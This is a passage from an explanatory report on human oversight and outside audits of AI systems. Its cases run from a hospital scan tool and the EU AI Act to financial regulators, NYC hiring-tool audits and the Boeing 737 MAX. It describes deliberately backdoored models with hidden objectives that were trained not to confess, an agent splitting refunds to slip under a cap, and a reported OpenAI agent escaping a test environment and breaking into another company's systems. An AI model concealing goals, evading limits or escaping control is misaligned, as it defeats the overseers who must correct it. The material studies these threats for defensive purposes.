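Gaube and colleagues answer these criticisms with a framework that defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By this standard, a radiologist's presence isn't enough to show that a hospital's oversight works.

Human oversight can have three aims, each more demanding than the last. The first is for a person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. The second is to catch wrong outputs while the system is running normally. The third is for the person and the system to do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, combinations of people and AI do not achieve this. An operator that promises this improvement but has only enough staff to take over when the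 system fails will not deliver it.

Monitoring works only if the signs of trouble are *available* to the overseer in time, she *notices* them, and she *interprets* them correctly. Suppose the scan tool misses a bleed and marks the scan as clear. If the hospital's software sends clear scans to the bottom of the queue, she may not see the scan for hours. If she opens it promptly but has 40 more to read, she may overlook the bleed. Or she may notice a bright spot but decide it is a flaw in the image because the tool found nothing.

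Different failures need different remedies. A radiologist who has seen the spot and misread it needs training, feedback on past cases, or a colleague to ask, and reordering the queue won't help her. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that such colleagues are a large part of what makes oversight work, because professionals develop their judgment by consulting and disagreeing with each other. A system that sounds certain may make them less likely to ask. Banks presents this as a theory and does not test whether people who consult colleagues catch more of an AI system's errors.

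Once the overseer has recognised a problem, she must be *capable* of intervening. She needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and if several people share the job, she must know who does what. Intervening must also be *feasible*. A hospital may let any radiologist suspend the scan tool, but she will hesitate if doing so would leave the emergency department with a six-hour backlog.

### One fault at three layers

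The radiologist works in what Gaube and colleagues call the real-time layer of oversight, where people correct individual outputs before they cause harm. They argue that effective oversight often needs at least two more layers. In the systemic layer, people look for patterns across many cases and change the system or the way staff use it. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties. The table adapts Gaube and colleagues' head-scan example to an invented fault, in which the tool misses more bleeds after the hospital installs a new scanner.

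| Layer | Who | What they might notice | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologist | A bleed on a scan that the tool marked as clear | Overrule the tool for that patient |
| Systemic | Clinical safety officer, hospital committee, developer | A rise in missed bleeds since the new scanner arrived | Stop using the tool with that scanner, or retrain the model |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Reports from patients which suggest that the tool falls short of what the contract promised | Require the developer to retrain the model |

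The radiologist can't oversee the tool alone because she sees too few of its misses. Suppose the tool used to miss one bleed in 100 and now misses five, and each radiologist sees 20 patients with bleeds a month. She would go from seeing about one miss every five months to about one a month, which she could easily put down to bad luck. A safety officer with reports from ten radiologists would see the monthly total rise from about two to ten, and would see that all the extra misses came from one scanner.

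The officer can see this only if the radiologists report the errors they correct. A radiologist who fixes an error without reporting it protects that patient but leaves the rest of the hospital unaware of the fault. Error reports also leave out every bleed that both the radiologist and the tool missed, and those are the ones that harm patients. To find them, the hospital would have to follow up with patients after discharge or have a second radiologist reread some of the scans marked as clear.

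The people who oversee an AI system need to share what they learn with its users, as well as hear from them. If a safety officer learns that an AI tool is unreliable with a new scanner, the radiologist who uses it needs to know before her next shift.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for organisations to fill in, and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed that two overseers shared a responsibility that each might leave to the other. This suggests that filling in the template can reveal gaps in an oversight plan. Gaube and colleagues have not shown that using it reduces harm, and they acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to measure whether oversight works. Outside audits can add another layer of oversight, but auditors face the same measurement problem.

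### Making people think first

An operator can also change when a person sees the AI system's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people who chose ingredients to make meals healthier. The researchers used "cognitive forcing", which interrupts the quick judgment people make when an answer is already on the screen. Some participants had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI system's suggestion. Others had to wait for it or press a button to see it.

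These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, so they may be least helpful to the users most inclined to accept whatever the system suggests.

An operator that chose its screens by user ratings would probably reject the ones that made people think. A hospital can require its staff to use an unpopular screen, but a company selling a chatbot to the public risks losing customers to a rival with an easier screen.

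Forming an opinion before seeing an AI's output works only if the person can form a useful one alone. A radiologist can read a scan before she sees the tool's result, which also keeps her practising the skill she needs to check it. Someone supervising an agent that has searched 200 websites can't do the search first without making the agent pointless. Reading the scan first also delays the radiologist, and when a patient may be bleeding, a hospital might reasonably want her to see the tool's warning at once. The hospital could show urgent warnings immediately and make her commit to an opinion first only on scans the tool has marked as clear, provided that the absence of a warning doesn't reveal the tool's result.

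Designers can also make a process stop until a person approves the result. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a tool that uses language models to help researchers review the published evidence on a question. It drafts each stage of the review, and the researcher has to approve the search strategy, choose which papers to include, and approve the final report.

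After using the tool for about 15 minutes, 63 participants, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, filled in a questionnaire. They rated its usability at 3.78 out of 5 on average. Their trust in AI-written summaries without further human checking averaged 3.02, the lowest score of any positively worded item, though 22 of the 63 (34.9%) rated their trust at 4 or 5. People who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust unchecked summaries more, but the correlation was modest (0.30).

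Islam and colleagues conclude that mandatory checkpoints do not by themselves ensure that oversight happens. This is a reasonable warning, but their study is weak evidence for it. The questionnaire measured attitudes, so participants who would trust an unchecked summary may still have read theirs carefully when the tool stopped for approval. The study also had no version without checkpoints, so trust might have been even higher without them. A stronger test would plant false statements in the summaries and count how many people approved them.

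The finding fits what happens when coding agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading the requests. A checkpoint only guarantees that someone clicks. To get the researcher to check the summary, a designer could ask her for something she can produce only by checking, such as the sentence in a source that supports a claim. This could backfire, since people in Beck and colleagues' experiment rejected fewer figures when each rejection required extra typing. The designer would have to make approving a wrong answer at least as much work as rejecting it.

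### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires some of these conditions for AI systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and border control, and many of those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for operators to interpret its outputs and use it properly. Developers must also supply instructions that describe its accuracy and limitations, when it may cause harm, and how to oversee it. These requirements focus more on where a system fails than on how it works.

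Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to notice when it is behaving abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its outputs correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
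- stop the system safely

A separate duty, in Article 26, obliges operators to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These provisions match the framework's conditions fairly well, and they account for the fact that a person can be present and still fail. The duty to stay aware of automation bias is the weakest of them. Skitka's students knew that their aid could make mistakes and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A developer could probably cite a paragraph in the manual as evidence that it had made overseers aware of the bias, even if they caught no more errors as a result. According to Gaube and colleagues, the legal requirements are hard to turn into testable criteria. One possible test is to insert known errors into an overseer's normal work and record how many she catches, much as airport security services insert images of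 fake weapons into X-ray screens.

Article 86 lets a person ask an operator to explain a decision that significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful, if the operator based it on the output of certain high-risk systems. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could use this right, but a patient whose bleed the scan tool missed probably could not, because Article 86 covers only the Act's list of sensitive uses. A tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device isn't on that list.

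Articles 13 and 14 were originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Under that agreement, these duties would not apply to a European hospital's scan tool until August 2028. The Commission did not propose to postpone Article 86. But the right it grants depends on the Act's classification of high-risk systems, which is in the postponed part, so the right may be of little use before December 2027.

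### Why financial regulators doubt the human in the loop

Financial regulators have begun to question one popular form of oversight, the *human in the loop*, in which a person approves each decision before it takes effect. Alexander (May 2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, thought it more important for firms to keep overall accountability.

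The following month, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that she expected AI agents to trade in financial markets and make payments for consumers with growing independence. She said that having a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements might be needed.

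Breeden also described a danger that no reviewer inside a single firm could see. If many firms' trading agents react to the same event in the same way, they could make a market fall further, even if each trade looks sensible to the person approving it. She asked whether markets need safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. A circuit breaker responds to what the market does, so it can stop the models from selling even if nobody understands why they are selling.

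Some of the firms that the Bank regulates see the problem similarly. In three discussions it hosted in late 2025, participants from banks and insurers said that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and that the traditional way of checking a model, which emphasises how it turns inputs into outputs, no longer worked well for the most complex models (Bank of England, 2026). Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. Banks have an interest in rules that let them automate faster, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a neutral party's would be. But their complaint about complexity matches what researchers who study models' internals report.

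The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft published in June, describes forms of oversight that could replace human approval of every AI decision. It keeps a human in the loop for decisions where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. For a customer service chatbot, it suggests that people step in only when there are signs of trouble, such as a frustrated customer. For highly independent agents, people would set the boundaries and keep the ability to shut them down.

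The draft also suggests checking the overseers. A bank would look into cases where staff approve everything an agent recommends, or override it so often that something must be wrong with the agent. It would reward staff for the quality of their decisions and assign monitoring to people who had not helped build the system. It would learn more from examining a sample of approved actions than from the approval rate, which is only a clue.

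The final version, which the FSB published in October, put more emphasis on people. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB wanted firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must get human approval. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *全球金融监管标准制定机构呼吁：银行、企业要加强对AI智能体的人工监管* (2026) that the FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as synthetic employees. A firm can discipline an employee who breaks the rules, and thinking of an agent in that way might make it less clear which person is responsible for it.

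The officials' doubts in May can be reconciled with the final guidance in October, because a person may give real attention to each of 20 risky actions a day but can't do so for 2,000 routine ones. The FSB's practices are not binding, and no published trial compares banks that follow them with banks that do not.

### When limits should replace a reviewer

Suppose a bank's agent pays 2,000 refunds a day, averaging £20 each. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need more than 33 hours a day. The bank could instead let the agent pay refunds of up to £100 by itself, cap the total of these at £60,000 a day, and send larger refunds to the reviewer. If 1% of refunds are above £100, the reviewer has 20 to check and can spend ten minutes on each. The cap also prevents a faulty agent from paying out more than £60,000 a day without the reviewer's approval, even if nobody understands the fault.

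The limits would not catch a £20 refund sent to the wrong customer. To find such errors, a reviewer could check 50 randomly chosen small refunds a day. If 2% were wrong and she recognised the errors, she would find about one a day, enough to notice a problem within a week. The agent could also get around the £100 limit by splitting a £500 refund into five, so the bank would need another limit on the total each customer can receive.

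Limits on an AI system are better than a human reviewer when the system acts faster than anyone can check, when tests show that reviewers miss most of the errors, or when the damage is permanent. But the operator has to describe the danger in advance, and "never pay more than £100 without approval" is much easier to enforce than "never treat a grieving customer insensitively." A reviewer is better when harm depends on circumstances that no rule captures, and when she has enough time and an independent way to judge the output. The radiologist can judge the output independently, but she needs the hospital to give her enough time.

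Because nobody can list everything an agent might do wrong, an operator can instead list what it is allowed to do. The FSB draft recommends giving each agent only the access it needs for its task, and keeping it away from outside systems until the firm is confident that it can use them safely. This works well for an agent that pays refunds, but less well for a general assistant, which is useful because its owner can ask it for things she did not foresee. Every limit also blocks some harmless actions, and if it blocks too many, staff will ask for exceptions until the limit has little effect.

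An agent may ignore a limit that exists only as an instruction, so it is safer to enforce the limit in a separate system, such as payment software that rejects any transfer above £100. Such controls can fail too. In July 2026, according to 金融界, an OpenAI agent got out of a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Operators therefore have to test the limits they set by trying to make an agent break them, which the FSB draft also recommends. People can do this before the agent goes live, when they do not have to match its speed.

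Some tasks suit neither simple rules nor quick human review. An agent that negotiates contracts for a company might agree to a clause that seems harmless but proves ruinous two years later. No simple rule would forbid the clause, and a hurried reviewer would probably approve it. If the company can't give a lawyer enough time to read the contract properly, it should not let the agent sign.

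## What can outside audits establish, and do they earn trust?

A hospital can limit a scan tool, test it and train the people who watch it, but its patients mostly have to take the hospital's word that these measures work. An *audit* is an examination of a system or its operator, against stated criteria, by someone other than those who run it. It gives patients an outsider's judgment to rely on. People already depend on such examinations for things they don't understand. Few patients could explain how their medicine works, and few shareholders have looked through their companies' books, so patients rely on drug trials and shareholders rely on accountants.

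### Trusting what nobody can follow

The philosophical case for this comes from *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply it to medical AI under the name computational reliabilism. They argue that if a system for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable, hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose is right, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

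The staff then need evidence of reliability that doesn't depend on following the calculation, and Durán and Jongsma list four kinds. Developers can compare the system's outputs with known solutions and experimental data, and they can check that a result does not come from a poor simplification in the model. The other two kinds are the system's history of successes and failures and expert assessment of the system. In a reply to critics, *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they add that the list is open and unranked, and that trust comes in degrees. Degrees of trust suit a doctor, who can be more or less confident in a dose, but an auditor who has to pass or fail a system needs a threshold for how much evidence is enough, which the theory does not provide.

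Reliability also doesn't settle what to do with an output. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both accept the prediction, and no audit of the system's accuracy could show which of them is right.

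A high accuracy figure may not even justify belief. In 2016 Wu and Zhang presented a program that, they reported, could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces with about 95% accuracy. Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, argue that this record does not justify believing the program, because no scientific theory connects facial features with crime. (It may have picked up some other difference between the photographs, much as another program told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.)

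Durán and colleagues want forensic tools that compare voices or faces to be backed by scientific and social evidence as well as test results. They expect expert witnesses to rely more on the technical tests, and judges and jurors to look more at whether scientists accept the method and whether the expert is properly certified. Patients are in much the same position as jurors. An audit lets them trust an auditor's competence and honesty instead of a machine's workings.

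### When a good record stops applying

A test record is evidence about cases like the ones tested. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) argues that such a record can't by itself justify belief in a deep learning model's reliability. Training can produce many models that do equally well on the test data but behave very differently in use. Because the models are opaque, scientists struggle to tell which will fail, or when. The real world may also contain many more unusual cases than the test set.

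Software that people can read has the same problem when its surroundings change. Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, recounts the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket about 37 seconds after launch. Engineers had reused navigation software that had worked properly on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the software had reserved. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

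The philosopher Paul Humphreys held that one egregious error can end our trust in an algorithm, however rarely it errs. Durán uses the Ariane case to reply that such errors happen when some piece of evidence for reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. In that case, nobody had properly checked that the old software suited the new rocket. The reply is fair, but it helps an auditor only if she can recognise the gap beforehand, because someone can find a missing check after any disaster.

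Medicine offers a partial answer. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors can rely on drugs that trials have shown to work, even if nobody fully understands how they work, and that medical AI could earn trust in the same way. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can we test AI like we test drugs?*, add that a drug trial also provides information about how to use the drug, such as the dose, the timing and the kinds of patient it suits. They distinguish reliability under the tested conditions from reliability in a new setting. A doctor uses the trial's information to judge whether her patient is similar enough to the trial's participants.

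An AI audit would need to supply the same kind of information. A hospital that buys a scan tool should learn which scanners and patients the auditor tested it on, and who read the results. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, an AI system that recommended cancer treatments, differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital, so an unqualified certificate of reliability would have misled at least one of them.

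Trials can also test a tool together with the people who use it. Ratti and Zuchowski describe one that randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their mammograms read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. Cancer detection rates were similar, and staff had much less work when one person read with the AI system. Nobody had to explain how the model works to establish this. But the finding applies to the version tested, and an update could make it out of date.

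### Outcomes, internals and procedures

Auditors can look at different things, and each requires its own access. The table shows what an auditor of the head-scan tool might ask.

| What the auditor examines | A question she might ask | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Does the tool miss more bleeds in women than in men? | Records of past results, or the ability to submit scans and see the outputs |
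| Internals | Could the model fail in ways that ordinary tests don't trigger? | The model's weights and activations, and ideally permission to retrain a copy |
| Procedures | Did the developer train it on suitable patients, and does the hospital act on reports of errors? | Training data, documents, internal test results and access to staff |

An audit can examine both an AI system's effects and the procedures for managing it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which borrows from financial auditing, proposes examining how a hiring tool affects different groups and how the employer governs it and assesses its risks. Examining procedures also shows whether an organisation carries out the compliance layer of its oversight or only documents it.

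*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) reported that outside auditors of the leading models had mostly been limited to querying them. Queries can reveal failures but can't rule out others, because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. And with only query access, an auditor whose dangerous request is refused can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a separate filter.

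An auditor with the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. She can retrain a copy to see whether a harmful ability that the developer suppressed comes back. She can also use probes, which are classifiers that detect information in the model's activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If no probe could tell whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. But a capable model probably does represent a user's politics, so this test will rarely rule out pandering.

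*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least query access. It defends queries on the grounds that they show how the system actually behaves, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk than deeper access. This does not rule out wanting deeper access as well.

Companies worry that auditors with more access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run tests through an interface that doesn't expose the weights, or work on the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already see confidential records, and can be punished under contracts and laws if they misuse what they learn.

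### How much queries can find

Queries alone may be enough to audit a small model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, then made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each, such as predicting too little risk for some group of patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. It could only submit patients' details and see the predictions, and nobody told it about the planted flaws.

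GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits of the altered copies (96%). A program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws. Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two clean models, but this hardly improved the accuracy of its descriptions of those models.

It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, but 15% of all 1,089 described something the program could not find in the model. On average, each audit produced about 11 checkable reports, of which six or seven failed. A hospital that received such a list would still have to work out which items mattered.

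The models had only 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure, and the planted flaws were large. In the under-prediction cases, a patient who should have received an estimate of 50% would have received 27%. A language model accepts any text, so auditors may never think of the only request that makes it misbehave.

### Searching for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could find an objective that a language model had learned to conceal. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score well with reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, it had learned that these programs supposedly give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams that knew nothing about this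 training had three days to investigate the model.

Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but only one team failed, and it failed once. The successful teams had two things the fourth lacked, the weights and the training data, so the result can't show which mattered more. The training data included documents describing the reward models' supposed preferences, and an auditor who found those would have had most of the answer.

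Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent audited the models. It could chat with each one and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

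| What the agent could use | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a tool that steered the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a second AI model that wrote many varied texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |

The best tool didn't use the model's internals, though it did require raw text completion, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't offer its users. Tools that read or changed the activations helped with some models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Among those with weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference with models that had learned from examples. The model in the 2025 exercise had learned partly from documents too, so it may have been an unusually easy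 target.

Access to a model's internals could still help auditors more than these figures suggest. The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use its tools or missed the evidence in their output. It also had no access to the training data.

In any case, an audit that finds nothing is limited reassurance. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and an auditor finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the model is hiding something falls from 10% to about 4.5%:

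(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 0.045

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City has required audits of some commercial AI systems since July 2023. Its Local Law 144 covers tools that score or rank people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, using a number called the impact ratio:

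impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

This is a narrow audit of outcomes. A tool that picked candidates at random would tend to do very well on it. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, the audit tests one contract, equal selection rates, so a candidate would be wrong to infer from a good result that the tool can recognise a good employee.

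*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search made in the first months, in autumn 2023, when 155 students looked for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including a few that employers supplied later. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer decides whether that describes its own hiring, and outsiders have no way to check. Two companies could use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. (One said it had stopped using such tools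 for jobs in the city, so the law may have changed some behaviour that a count of published audits misses.)

The published results were suspiciously good. All but nine of the 386 impact ratios were at least 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that. Some auditors also had clients who paid for a required audit and then did not publish it. The researchers could not prove that employers were withholding bad results, but employers had a reason to, because a bad result could help someone sue them, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day.

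Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers on complying with the law, has some interest in making enforcement sound imminent, but the figures come from the comptroller.

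Mandatory audits may still work, despite New York's experience. The city let employers decide whether they needed an audit, gave them a reason to hide bad results, and seldom checked. A law could fix each of those problems, for instance by making auditors send every report to a public register.

### Who audits the AI companies?

The leading US developers are about to hire outside auditors under looser terms. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to do so by 31 December 2026. The companies will also set up internal safety teams. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before all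 the criteria are settled.

Outside reviewers can find problems that a company has missed. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI then extended that monitoring. But OpenAI had chosen to give METR access. If a company can select its auditor, limit what the auditor sees and decide whether to publish the findings, the public learns little from a favourable report.

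In early 2024, Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits. In financial auditing, they note, US law sets requirements for auditors' independence and a public board holds auditors to common standards. But formal independence may not be enough to ensure honest reporting. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution showing that both companies and third-party auditors reported false data.

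An auditor also depends on what a company's employees feel able to say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), Korbak said that the stated problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also fear that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

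The public record doesn't show who is right. A company has good reason to protect secrets, some of which could be dangerous if they leaked, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while talking to a legitimate auditor. But if employees can't tell which conversations could get them fired, they will say less, and the auditor won't know what they left out. Companies and auditors could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance what staff may disclose and letting an outsider settle disputes. Casper and colleagues suggest something similar for disputes over an auditor's requests for access.

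### Do labels change what people trust?

Most people will never read an audit report, but they may see a label or certificate based on one. The evidence that this affects their trust is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advisers, cites a 2008 study by Kim and others in which labels had no effect on trust, perhaps because participants didn't understand or recognise them, and a 2024 study that found no effect from AI certification labels. But a 2016 study, also by Kim and others, found that assurance seals on shopping websites made people more trusting and less worried.

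Familiarity might explain some of the difference. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews in which people distinguished trusting an AI system from trusting its label and the label's issuer. Many liked the idea of a central issuer. When a certificate comes from an organisation users have never heard of, they also have to judge whether to trust that organisation.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that they were talking to an AI system, and others saw a warning that it was sycophantic, with or without a description of the possible effects. The plain notice made no detectable difference. Both warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, which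 puts the average person who saw a warning at roughly the 46th percentile of those who saw no label. The warnings had little effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people, which this report calls reliance. Certificates might work differently, but researchers who test them should measure people's behaviour as well as their stated trust.

A certificate should raise trust more when it is harder for a bad system to get one. Suppose half of the tools on a market are good, and an auditor passes 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. About 83% of the certified tools will be good. But suppose a company whose tool fails can quietly try two more auditors with the same pass rates and publish only a pass. Nearly half of the bad tools will get a certificate, and only about 67% of the certified tools will be good. The certificate looks the same in both markets, so a user who trusts it equally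 in both is not responding to the difference in quality.

To test whether labels raise trust only in systems that deserve it, researchers would have to vary the system and the label separately. Some participants would see a certificate on a good system and others on a bad one, and researchers would record how often each group accepted wrong outputs. The warning experiment couldn't test this because every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot. If a certificate led people to check a bad system less, it could do harm even when most certified systems were good.

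## How has confidence been rebuilt after failures in high-stakes use?

After a serious failure, the organisation behind a system can try to rebuild confidence by disclosing what went wrong, letting outsiders test the repair, redesigning the system, or paying for the harm. Some of these remedies improve the system, while others mainly change how people feel about it. People may also go back to an unrepaired system because they have forgotten the failure or have no alternative.

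### Software that pilots had not heard of

The Boeing 737 MAX used conventional automation, and Boeing's engineers could read every rule in its software. But Boeing had not told pilots that one of the software's functions existed.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, this would have made the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down when the plane met the air at a steep angle.

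According to the US Justice Department, two Boeing technical pilots learned in 2016 of an important change to MCAS and hid it from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NBC DFW's *Boeing to Pay $2.5 Billion to Resolve Fraud Charge* reports that the FAA then deleted all information about MCAS from its report on pilot training, so airlines' manuals left it out. Boeing admitted the deception in court documents, according to AVweb's *Boeing Agrees to Pay $2.5 Billion In DOJ Settlement*. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

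In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. According to the *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020), the plane's flight control software, MCAS, relied on one sensor and pushed the nose down because of a false reading. The pilots could counter this with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. After several rounds, pulling on the control column could no longer hold the nose up.

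Nine days after the crash, the FAA tried to solve the problem by ordering crews to follow a revised emergency procedure if they encountered certain conditions. Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. Flight data show that neither crew could cope with the moving tail and the failed sensor's other effects at once. The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March 2019, and Boeing redesigned MCAS.

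| Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could set off MCAS | MCAS compares two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could act repeatedly on the same false reading | MCAS acts once, and again only after the angle has returned to normal |
| Repeated commands could overpower the pilots | MCAS stops while the pilots can still control the plane with the column alone |
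| A warning that the sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | The warning works on every MAX |

Boeing also added or revised eight emergency procedures, and US airline pilots had to complete special training before flying the plane. But the FAA no longer relied on pilots to respond quickly, and required the plane to stay safe after any foreseeable failure of this part of the tail, however long the crew took to carry out the procedure. This addresses Bainbridge's problem, that people must take over from automation at the worst moment, by making that moment less dangerous.

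The FAA was correcting its own mistake as well as Boeing's on the 737 MAX, so its assurance alone was weak evidence that the plane was safe. Experts who had not worked on the original approval examined the fixes, and nine foreign regulators joined a review of that approval. Europe's regulator, EASA, published its own design review, *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after its staff had spent more than 60,000 hours on the work.

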